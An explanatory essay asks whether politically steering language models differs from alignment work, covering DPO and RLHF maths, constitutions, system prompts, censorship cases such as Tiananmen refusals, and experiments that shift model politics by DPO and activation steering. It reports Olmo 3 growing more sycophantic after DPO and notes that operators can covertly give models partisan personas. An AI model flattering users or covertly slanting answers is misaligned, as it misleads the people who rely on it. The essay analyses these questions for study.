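# Can Steering an AI Model Toward a Political Viewpoint Be Told Apart from Ordinary Alignment Work?

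## How a model's answers are shaped, and what is in dispute

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The firms and institutes that build these models also train them to refuse some requests, correct some claims and present some subjects in a set way. Researchers call this work alignment, which means making an AI system behave according to some people's intentions or values. People disagree about whose intentions and which values should count, and this is part of the dispute.

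Political steering means changing a model so that its answers favour one side of a political dispute. That side may be that of a party, a government or the AI company's owner, and the term does not imply that the change is right or wrong. Steering matters more as more people use AI to look things up. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite a survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025, mostly to find information. They argue that censors can use alignment methods as readily as safety teams can.

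Three parties have a hand in any answer. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the user talks to it. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the operator, which can confuse anyone who goes back to them.)

### Where the shaping happens

A developer can shape a model's answers at several points, from choosing the first training text to checking the finished answer. Most commercial developers publish little about what they do at each point. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training for a family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

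In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. For Olmo 3, this came to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ball and Hackemann describe two kinds of filter for deciding what goes into the collection: simple rules, such as a list of blocked websites or a count of "dirty words" on a page, and classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text by quality or subject. A model cannot repeat a fact that the filter removed unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Changing a filter is also expensive, because the new one takes effect only when the developer trains the model again from the start.

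Filtering the training text still leaves a model that imitates all sorts of writers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Alignment training, which follows the initial training on text, is meant to select the wanted answers from everything the model could produce.

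The simplest of these stages uses examples. The developer collects requests with good answers written out in full, and trains the model to produce similar answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 procedure, gives the number of such examples as 2.1 million. This stage is still a small part of the whole effort. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days to train and evaluate their 32-billion-parameter model, and everything after pretraining took roughly nine of those days. An organisation that cannot afford to build a model from scratch may well be able to retrain a finished one.

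Developers also train models on ratings, for which people, or models used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the older form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Whoever recruits the raters and writes their instructions has considerable influence over the result.

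Developers set out some of their influence over a model's answers in written principles. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes a method known as constitutional AI, in which the developer first trains the model on answers revised to fit excerpts from a document of principles, then uses reinforcement learning with feedback based on the document instead of human ratings. The best-known such document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, which states that its content directly shapes the behaviour of the firm's Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the firm uses the document to generate training data and rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour that the firm uses to train and test its models.

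Beltoft and colleagues point out that comparative ratings leave their values unstated, while people can read, cite and argue with a document of written principles. Such a document still only states what the developer intends, and Anthropic and OpenAI both concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

Two further controls come after training. Both are easy to add, but they leave the model's underlying knowledge and tendencies unchanged. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, often hidden from the user. Anyone with access to it can rewrite it in minutes. An output classifier is a separate program that checks the model's answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical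 of Xi Jinping and then saw a refusal replace it. A filter of this kind is the likely explanation.

### Preference optimisation on one pair of answers

The mathematics of training on comparisons shows exactly where a judgement about content enters. This training, called preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues devised a version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), that does this without the separate scoring model that RLHF needs. DPO remains in use. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists it among the training stages of the open models OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

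Suppose a user asks, "Should the country admit more immigrants?" Answer A sets out the main arguments on each side. Answer B argues for the policy of one party. A rater marks A as the better answer. For this one pair, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$
L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \log R(y_w) - \beta \log R(y_l)\Bigr), \qquad \text{where } R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
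$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the request, here the question about immigration.
- $y_w$ is the answer marked as preferred (the "winner", here A), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser", here B).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ for request $x$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from just before this stage.
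- $R(y)$ is therefore how many times as likely answer $y$ has become since this stage began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model close to that copy.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The full objective averages this loss over all the pairs in the data set.

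The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice. Under this model, each answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the score can be written as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Both answers reply to the same request, so this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression in the large brackets.

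At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $R$ equals 1 for both answers, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training makes A ten times as likely as it was and B a tenth as likely. The expression in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46$, and the loss falls to about 0.49. If a different rater then marks B as the winner and nothing else changes, the loss is about 0.95, and training will push the model the other way, towards the one-party argument.

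Whoever labels the answers $w$ and $l$ decides which one should win, before the calculation starts. The formula has no term for truth, harm or balance, or for who did the labelling. RLHF is the same in this respect, since its scoring model learns from whatever the raters chose.

Labels can be assigned without judging each pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, the developers always labelled the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went along with users' assertions, a fault called sycophantic agreement, more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it. Training on those pairs alone also produced a higher rate of sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by another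 model, GPT-4.1. This is one small model and one kind of fault, but it shows that a model's answers can acquire a tendency that nobody chose. A slanted answer alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody wanted the slant.

### The technical problem and the normative problem

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, divide alignment into the technical problem of making a model follow a chosen standard and the normative problem of choosing that standard. They classify RLHF and constitutional AI as technical methods and criticize other writers for treating them as ways of choosing values. A committee of ethicists or an assembly of citizens could write the constitution or decide what raters should reward, and the training would run the same way.

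Progress on the technical problem does not carry over to the normative one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that, outside mathematics, even a highly capable model could not work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Working from a goal alone may be enough in mathematics, where there are objective criteria of success.

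The two problems are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest. Choosing the larger model's answer every time looks like an engineering shortcut, but in Olmo 3 it affected how readily the model agrees with people. The distinction is still useful because complaints about political steering are usually about the standard. A critic who objects that a model argues for one party may be objecting to training that worked perfectly.

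### Three questions in one

"Can steering be told apart from alignment?" runs together at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

1. Do the two activities use the same methods? This is a question about engineering, and someone who could inspect the training data and the model could investigate it directly.
2. Does some property of the change separate them? Candidates include the truth of what the model is trained to assert, the harm a refusal prevents, neutrality between viewpoints, the motive behind the change, and whether the developer discloses it.
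3. Does the answer reduce to who decides? On this view no feature of the change itself marks it as steering, and what matters is whether the people who set the standard had the right to set it.

Someone can answer yes to the question about methods without answering no to the question about properties. Ball and Hackemann, for example, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic" but still distinguish misuse from other uses. Who decides on the standard is also a separate question from whether the standard is good, since an unelected firm might pick an excellent standard and a parliament might pick a poor one. The parliament would still have legitimacy, meaning the rightful power to set the standard, which the firm may lack. Some authors hope to provide legitimacy by giving the people affected a say in the choice.

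### Four test cases

Any proposed dividing line should give a clear result on particular examples. In each of the following cases a developer trains a model to do one thing:

1. refuse to give instructions for making a bomb;
2. correct users who deny that humans are causing climate change;
3. refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989, when the Chinese government put down pro-democracy protests in Beijing;
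4. argue for one party's immigration policy when a user asks a neutral question about immigration.

The model's outward behaviour does not separate the cases many readers will want to call alignment (bomb and climate) from those they will want to call steering (Tiananmen and immigration). The model refuses in both the bomb and Tiananmen cases, and it takes a side on a politically disputed subject in both the climate and immigration cases. It also matters that the user in the immigration case has not asked for a partisan argument, because a model that writes one on request, and would write the opposite one for the next person, is doing something different.

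The first three cases have close counterparts in real systems. Ball and Hackemann say the makers of two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, have them refuse to discuss Tiananmen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has worked examples similar to all four cases. The model should refuse to give the steps to build a bomb, under a rule that neither operators nor users can override. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, it should give the position with the strongest scientific support. Asked about Tiananmen Square, it should describe the protests and the massacre. The document lists an evasive reply as a violation because refusing to discuss a polarising event "is itself a form of agenda". Asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should give the arguments on both sides.

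So OpenAI's defaults accept something like the first two cases and reject something like the last two. This is one developer's answer to the normative problem, and a reader who doubts the sorting still needs a reason for it. The document also allows a version of the immigration case, because its balance on political questions is a default that operators may switch off. In one example, the operator instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

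## The argument that only the favoured narratives differ

OpenAI wants its models to refuse bomb-making instructions and to describe the Tiananmen killings. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI has picked the accounts it approves of, just as the Chinese government has picked its own. Set out in steps, the sceptic's argument runs like this:

1. Alignment methods serve any purpose.
2. Every use of them suppresses or alters what the model would otherwise produce.
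3. No untouched model is neutral, so there is no fair starting point from which to measure a distortion.
4. Alignment and political steering therefore differ only in which narratives they favour.

Few writers accept all four steps. Reboot's *AI Alignment is Censorship* accepts as much of the argument as any, though part of its case is tactical. It calls the label "censorship" critical for holding AI producers, and the states that influence them, to account, which may be a good reason to use the word but isn't evidence that it is accurate. Other writers defend one or two of the premises, sometimes while rejecting the conclusion.

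### Methods that serve any purpose

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann make the fullest case that the methods have no purpose of their own. They point out that nothing in the methods guarantees that the people using them have good intentions. They therefore call alignment dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. They compare it to nuclear physics, which produced both nuclear power and the atomic bomb.

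They divide the harmful uses into censorship, which hides information, and manipulation, which distorts what the user believes. A developer can train a model to withhold historical facts with the same methods used to make it withhold bomb-making instructions. Better safety tools also help censors. If researchers find a way to make output classifiers more accurate at detecting weapons recipes, a government can use it to detect criticism of its leader more accurately.

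*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. It reviews 94 much-cited papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely instead on preferences, meaning whichever of two answers somebody chose. The sample is biased toward this result because Smart and colleagues built it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback. Still, a method that treats any preference as a value will treat a censor's preference as one too.

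The sceptic's first premise is plausible for the training procedure, which can be content-neutral, but false for the trained model, which favours some answers over others. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) challenges the neutrality thesis, the view that technology carries no values of its own. It points out that if the thesis were correct, nobody could align an AI system with values at all, and argues that AI systems can carry values because they choose between options.

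Ball and Hackemann concede much to the sceptic. They write that "every form of alignment suppresses or alters the output in some way", and they doubt that any single model will ever be fully neutral. They also accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that scientists' backgrounds will influence how they judge borderline cases. But they do not accept the sceptic's conclusion, and they count some uses, such as those that violate internationally recognised human rights, as misuse even on the strictest definition.

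Ball and Hackemann also answer critics on both sides. One group would stop alignment research altogether, arguing that adults can decide for themselves what to read and that nobody asks Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. This group sees jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, as a kind of insurance for freedom, like virtual private networks for people living under internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reply that the harms of unaligned models are real. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, the help an unguarded model could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage systems could do as they act with less supervision.

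The other group thinks the danger is exaggerated, since a government can ban a model it dislikes, and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on states that can check what a model does. Many countries have no comparable law. Ball and Hackemann don't answer the point about bans, but one possible reply is that people know when their government has banned a model, while they may never notice that an answer has left something out.

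### Suppression and the missing default

The claim that alignment suppresses output has a mathematical side. RLHF rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalises it for drifting away from the frozen copy that serves as its reference. The usual penalty is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$
D = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
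$$

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO formula, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) points out that this penalty is lopsided. Suppose the frozen copy gives a certain answer 5% of the time, and training removes that answer completely while scaling up the others in proportion. $D$ is then about 0.05. If training instead raises an answer from once in 10,000 times to 5%, $D$ is about 0.26, roughly five times as much. Introducing an answer to which the copy assigned zero probability would make the penalty infinite. Feedback training can therefore thin out what a model already produces at a smaller penalty than it can introduce something new, and the paper describes the result as "cultural sorting" by the annotators' tastes.

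This arithmetic is the same for refusing to give bomb-making instructions and refusing to give an account of Tiananmen, so it cannot help anyone tell the two refusals apart. But it supports less than the sceptic may want, because "suppresses or alters" is so broad that it also covers training a model to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions, or to write in complete sentences. The premise is true because of that breadth, so it gives no information about politics.

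Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, give reason to think that models are not politically neutral before alignment training. If so, steering cannot be measured as distance from a neutral starting point. They sampled the training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral or had no political content, and the political ones averaged 5.4% of the pretraining text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining data set, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.55. In the smaller sets that Olmo 3's developers used after pretraining, political documents were rarer but the ratios were higher, at about 6.3 for written examples and 4.5 for preference pairs.

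The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice services. They presented each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the training documents, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Olmo 3 base model, which had pretraining but no alignment training, already leaned in the same directions as the finished versions.

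Each correlation rests on only eight issues, base models answer such questions inconsistently, and the result for Pythia was not statistically significant. The study also does not show that the documents caused the stances. But these limitations do not support the idea of a neutral starting point. The imbalance may even be larger than reported, because the sorting models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

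*Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) gives a Marxist interpretation of the same absence. The paper, which Kronlund-Drouault later revised, likens DPO and a related method called ORPO to propaganda posters. The comparison is partly right, because a poster that sets an admirable worker beside a contemptible one gives no reasons, and neither does a pair of answers marked "preferred" and "rejected". But a poster acts directly on citizens, while DPO acts on a model and reaches citizens only through the model's later answers. Those answers can include the best arguments on both sides, which would be unusual for a propaganda poster.

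Kronlund-Drouault also considers the default political, because it expresses the dominant ideology and helps maintain hegemony. Dominant ideology is the Marxist term for a ruling class's outlook when the rest of society takes it for common sense, and hegemony is the power that comes from that outlook going unquestioned. On this view, a developer who leaves a model alone has also taken a side.

The paper's experiments do not establish that much. Kronlund-Drouault found that political training strongly shifts the positions of political ideas relative to one another in a model's internal numerical space. This shows that training can change a model's politics, but not whose politics the model had at the start. The findings of Ceron and colleagues fit the Marxist reading awkwardly, because the models generally favoured a larger welfare state and opposed liberal economic policy, views that the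 owners of capital would not be expected to teach. A Marxist could reply that the ruling class now professes a mild welfare liberalism, but a theory that can explain either result is difficult to test.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) makes a version of this argument without a theory of class. It argues that feedback training favours the values and ways of speaking of the social groups that design the models, and so can impose them on everyone else without coercion. Researchers could test this by comparing the raters and designers with the people who use the models.

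### Christiano's separation of control from content

One response to the sceptic accepts much of this argument but denies that it is about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training on human preferences, set out this position in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), shortly after the release of ChatGPT. He uses "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building systems that are "trying to do what their designer wants them to do", which he separates from the question of what the designer ought to want.

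Christiano worked on alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. He worried that companies would use alignment to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive" products, and that people annoyed by them would turn against the research. If researchers solved the technical problem, he wrote, developers could decide whether their models produce sexual content or comment on current politics. Different developers could decide differently, customers could choose among them, and legislators could set limits. As an alignment researcher, he did not consider it his business to push for any of those decisions, except that nobody should deploy a system that carries a significant risk of killing everyone.

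Under Christiano's definition, a model that argues for one party's immigration policy is aligned if its developer wanted it to and misaligned if it drifted into the argument by accident. The definition therefore separates intended slants from unintended ones, but it groups developers who deliberately build in a partisan slant with those who train a model to refuse bomb-making instructions. It shifts the dispute to the developer's decision, much as Steingrüber and Baum's division between technical and normative problems does, but doesn't resolve it.

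In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Stephen Casper shared the worry about a backlash but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from present-day uses.

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that customers can choose a model that suits them only if there are enough models to choose from, and that the cost of large training runs may leave the market to a few big companies. Methods that make a model obey its designer would then concentrate power in those companies, or in governments. The commenter asked why people shouldn't work instead on AI that directly pursues the values of humanity as a whole. Christiano answered that he could not think of a technique that would work for humanity's overall values but fail for those of a smaller group. He also expected competition to keep the developers' profits reasonable.

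The commenter replied that the power need not be economic. Developers could collude to give all their models one ideology, and the commenter thought that no law prevents this and that some governments might welcome it. The companies would then have cultural power like that of universities, the press and social media today, but far fewer people would hold it. Christiano thought this would also be illegal if it served the company's preferences over the customers', and that it would make the companies an obvious political target. He thought it most likely to happen as a move by the dominant faction in a wider political conflict. He still held that alignment is distinct from such uses "even if it facilitates them", and that people who fear their opponents' use of AI should resist AI development itself rather than hope nobody will be able to control it.

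Christiano's answer about technique is persuasive, and it amounts to the sceptic's first premise, that a method for controlling a model works for whoever holds it. His answer about the law is less persuasive. Agreements between competitors may be illegal, but an owner can slant one company's model without any agreement, and Ball and Hackemann note that the US First Amendment may to some extent protect private companies that do this. On customer choice, another commenter in the thread recalled that when Stability AI retrained its image generator on data with sexual material filtered out, many users concluded that they had to train their own models. This suggests that users can leave when they notice a restriction and can afford an alternative. Users would not notice a subtle slant in a very large language model, and they could not afford an alternative to it.

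Christiano also considered the hope that AI might "by default" be disposed to seek the truth, and that alignment would only spoil this. He doubted that the default was so good, and added that developers have cruder ways of changing a model anyway. The sceptic agrees with him on this.

### Where the inferences fail

Suppose, then, that the premises are broadly true. The conclusion still needs three further steps, and each of them has a gap.

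The first inference is that people who use the same tool are doing the same thing. A teacher can use repetition to drill multiplication tables or party slogans, and philosophers of education have long argued over what makes drilling the slogans indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides their theories into those that focus on content, method, and outcome. If safety teams and censors use the same methods, that is evidence against distinguishing their work by method, but not against distinguishing it by content or outcome.

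The sceptic's word "narratives" also covers two different kinds of refusal. A model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions withholds the means of doing something, while one that refuses to discuss Tiananmen withholds an account of something that happened. This difference remains even if both refusals are wrong. But because the same tools produce both, an organisation that can produce one refusal can produce the other with little extra work. Ball and Hackemann describe this danger, which exists whether or not the two refusals are the same kind of act.

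The sceptic can also draw on the parallel with teaching. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel argues that attempts to define indoctrination by procedure fail in actual classrooms. One common test asks whether the teacher bypasses pupils' reasoning, but second-graders are only beginning to learn to reason. A flag on the wall favours some outlooks, a teacher in Idaho received a reprimand for a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", and bare walls would shape the pupils too. This supports the premise that no default is neutral, and it should worry anyone who hopes to identify political steering without looking at content. But Pavel does not conclude that all curricula are equally good. Pavel objects that people use the word "indoctrination" to avoid defending their judgements about what schools should teach.

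The second gap is between "value-laden" and "partisan", and philosophers of science have been working on a similar one. Holman and Wilholt's *The new demarcation problem* (2022) reports general agreement in their field that values necessarily play a role in research, which they take as a reason to start separating legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. In a talk also called *The New Demarcation Problem*, Holman contrasts managing the risk of error, which is unavoidable, with distorting research. A regulator who demands strong evidence before approving a drug is acting on a value, patient safety. A company that declares its drug superior after testing it on too few patients, or without a control group, is also acting on a value, its own profit. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, use a study like the company's to show how research can count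 as science and still be corrupt.

Much the same is true of the test cases. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb and arguing for one party's immigration policy in reply to a neutral question both express values, but only the second is partisan, because people in opposing parties mostly share the value behind the refusal, which is protecting life.

Climate change is a harder case because the correction rests on accuracy, a value nearly everyone claims to hold, yet suits one political camp better than another. Some values may also be less widely shared than they sound. Hagendorff argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that alignment's basic aims correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If he is right, the distinction between value-laden and partisan is less sharp for language models than the comparison with drug trials suggests,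 though it still exists.

The last gap is between "no default is neutral" and "all departures from the default are equal". The closest parallel is in the debate about nudges, which are small changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without removing any options. Defenders of nudging often say that every setting influences people somehow. *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) examines what this does and does not justify, using the example of a school cafeteria manager who can reliably predict what customers will choose under any arrangement of the food. The manager gets no moral credit for leaving the counter as it was, because leaving it is also a choice with known effects. Whether an arrangement is permissible then depends on its content, such as which foods it promotes.

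For language models, this means that a developer who has measured a slant in the base model cannot excuse it by saying that nobody put it there, or excuse a new slant by saying that the old model had one too. The content of each slant still needs defending. Ceron and colleagues take a similar position on their own results. They do not recommend equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, and point out that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism.

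The parallel holds only to the extent that developers can predict the effects of their choices. Ivanković and Moles contrast the expert manager with a novice who understands the effects of only one arrangement and decides to try it. Customers can fairly complain about the novice, who could have left things alone. AI developers are often in a position much like the novice's. For example, Olmo 3's training used a rule that always preferred the larger model's answer, and sycophantic agreement increased afterwards, though nobody had asked for it. When effects are this hard to foresee, there is still a modest case for treating a deliberate political change more severely than an inherited slant.

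### What a criterion would have to show

The sceptic's conclusion depends largely on the word "only". Two bottles may differ only in their contents, but that difference matters if one contains poison. Likewise, alignment and steering may differ only in the narratives they favour, but this is an objection only if no difference between narratives matters, whether in truth, harm or anything else, and none of the premises shows that.

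Anyone who thinks the difference matters still has to say what it is, and the sceptic's argument rules out any criterion that people can apply only after deciding which side of the political dispute is right. Supporters and opponents of a party's immigration policy should be able to agree from the same training data on whether the developer was steering, even if only one side likes the result. The climate case is a hard test, because someone who denies human-caused warming will also deny that the model is correcting an error. A defender of the criterion then has to point to standards of evidence that do not depend on anyone's politics.

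The difference also has to be a reason to object to steering. A rule that sorted the four cases by the length of the model's answer might happen to give the expected result, but answer length is no reason to object. The rule also has to cover inaction. If it applied only to what developers change, a company could pass while keeping a slant it had measured and liked.

Users see a model's answers but rarely the preference pairs, the instructions to raters or the discussions in which the company settled on them. An answer alone is poor evidence of why the model gives it. A criterion based on the developer's intentions may therefore be correct in principle but of little use to a journalist who has only a few hours to question a chatbot.

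It may also be a mistake to expect a single test. Resnik and Elliott describe how philosophers spent decades looking for conditions that every science meets and no pseudoscience does. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be open to disproof, but this excluded some basic principles of physics, which no single experiment can refute, and admitted astrological claims that anyone can test. Many philosophers now use a list of norms that research can meet to varying degrees, and Resnik and Elliott recommend the same approach to values in science. They compare it to sanitation ratings, where an A means full compliance and a B somewhat less.

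For language models, people could use a list of norms like this to reach clear verdicts on the bomb-making and immigration cases, and a qualified verdict on a case that meets some norms and fails others. But the norms can conflict. A model might give an accurate answer that its developer shaped for partisan reasons, or a one-sided answer under instructions that the developer has published in full. Somebody would then have to decide which norm matters more.

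## Whether the methods or the model's internals show a difference

A judge could try to avoid arguing about politics by starting with the engineering. The developer's records would show how it trained the model, and the model's internals might reveal a difference between political changes and safety changes. Both sides of a political dispute could recognise that difference.

### One procedure, two directions

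Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used DPO to train two small open models, Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, to express more left-wing views and, separately, more right-wing ones. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and built examples in which a model had to agree or disagree with each. Using both orders of the answer options gave them 20,000 examples for each direction. In the left-wing data, the preferred answer was the one a left-winger would give. In the right-wing data, the preferred and rejected answers ($y_w$ and $y_l$ in the DPO formula) were swapped.

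The models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues that Weeber and colleagues measured. They moved further to the right than to the left, which the researchers attribute to the models having started out left-leaning. The shift was almost as strong in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English, although all the training text was English. Checking the training data for slanted German text would therefore not have revealed the source of slanted German answers.

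The effect was weaker when the researchers asked for short opinionated texts. Almost all the models still leaned left in these texts, including most of those with right-wing training, though those leaned left less strongly. The researchers did not test whether the training had changed the models' other abilities, so the study doesn't show whether political training affects models more generally.

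Activation steering is just as reversible. It adds a direction to the model's internal numerical states while the model runs, without retraining it. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the internal states that liberal texts produced, did the same for conservative texts, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. The model's answers to the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, became more liberal or more conservative depending on which way they shifted the states along this direction. Directions computed from English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

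Steering also made some of the model's answers worse. At one setting, the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8 when the researchers steered towards liberal views, but stayed near zero when they steered towards conservative ones. In Romanian, steering towards conservative views produced more of these answers, an average of 25.6 compared with 4.5 for liberal views. An inspector might notice this damage, but it isn't consistently linked to either political direction. Gurgurov and colleagues warn against using the technique for covert manipulation and want products that use it to say so, but these recommendations concern how people use the technique rather than how it works.

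A political change might still show in what a model associates with political words. Kronlund-Drouault looked for this in the embeddings of a GPT-2 model, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. After the model was trained on Trotskyist texts, the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. "Stalin" and "Marx" moved slightly further apart, from 1,984 to 2,249. All three changes fit Trotskyist views. But the paper describes these word pairs as cherry-picked and gives no comparable figures for non-political training, so there is no way to tell how much movement is normal.

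Training on preferred and rejected answers made smaller, more predictable changes to fewer words. Kronlund-Drouault guesses that such training has a superficial effect, rather like an instruction to play a role.

### Tam's comparison of a model before and after alignment

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) investigates something close to that guess, again using Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released a base version and an Instruct version of this model, the latter after several rounds of alignment training, including DPO. Tam asked what this training did to the model's internal representation of American party politics.

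Tam first needed a way to measure partisanship inside the model, and built a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal state. The training data were 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, labelled by party. As the Instruct model processes a tweet, each of its 32 layers produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe learned how much weight to give each number in order to tell Republicans from Democrats, and it worked well at layer 18. Given one random tweet from each party, it would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The score is

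$$
s = h \cdot \omega
$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\omega$ is the list of learned weights. The dot means that each number in $h$ is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Positive scores go with Republican-sounding text and negative ones with Democratic-sounding text. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", "The Vietnam War was" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and scored the hidden state for each.

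| Scores over 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | about 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The text changed along with the scores. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". The Instruct model described both organizations in the third person and listed their positions. On abortion, the base model argued that access is a right, while the Instruct model called the subject complex and gave arguments on each side. On steak, a nonpolitical topic, both models gave ordinary advice.

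Tam points out that the base model's scores need careful interpretation, because the probe was trained on the Instruct model and alignment training rearranges what is active at layer 18. A high score in the base model therefore does not establish that the state is Republican in that model's own terms. Only a second probe, trained on the base model, could measure that. Tam uses $\omega$ as a common scale for comparing the two distributions, and notes that the base model's completions do seem to follow the scores.

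There are two more reasons to be cautious about the fourfold fall in range. First, the base model's highest score, for the Heritage Foundation prompt, is almost five standard deviations above its mean, so a single prompt accounts for much of the range. The standard deviation, which fell to less than a third of its base-model value, is a safer measure. Second, alignment training made the model more uniform in general, so some of the narrowing may have little to do with political parties. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each hidden state into a small number of active features, and found 706 different features in use across the prompts in the base model but only 244 in the Instruct model.

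Five of the features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy. They were occasionally active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. When Tam artificially added two of them, the base model's text became partisan while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text. Tam calls this functional neutrality, as opposed to structural neutrality, in which the structure would be gone.

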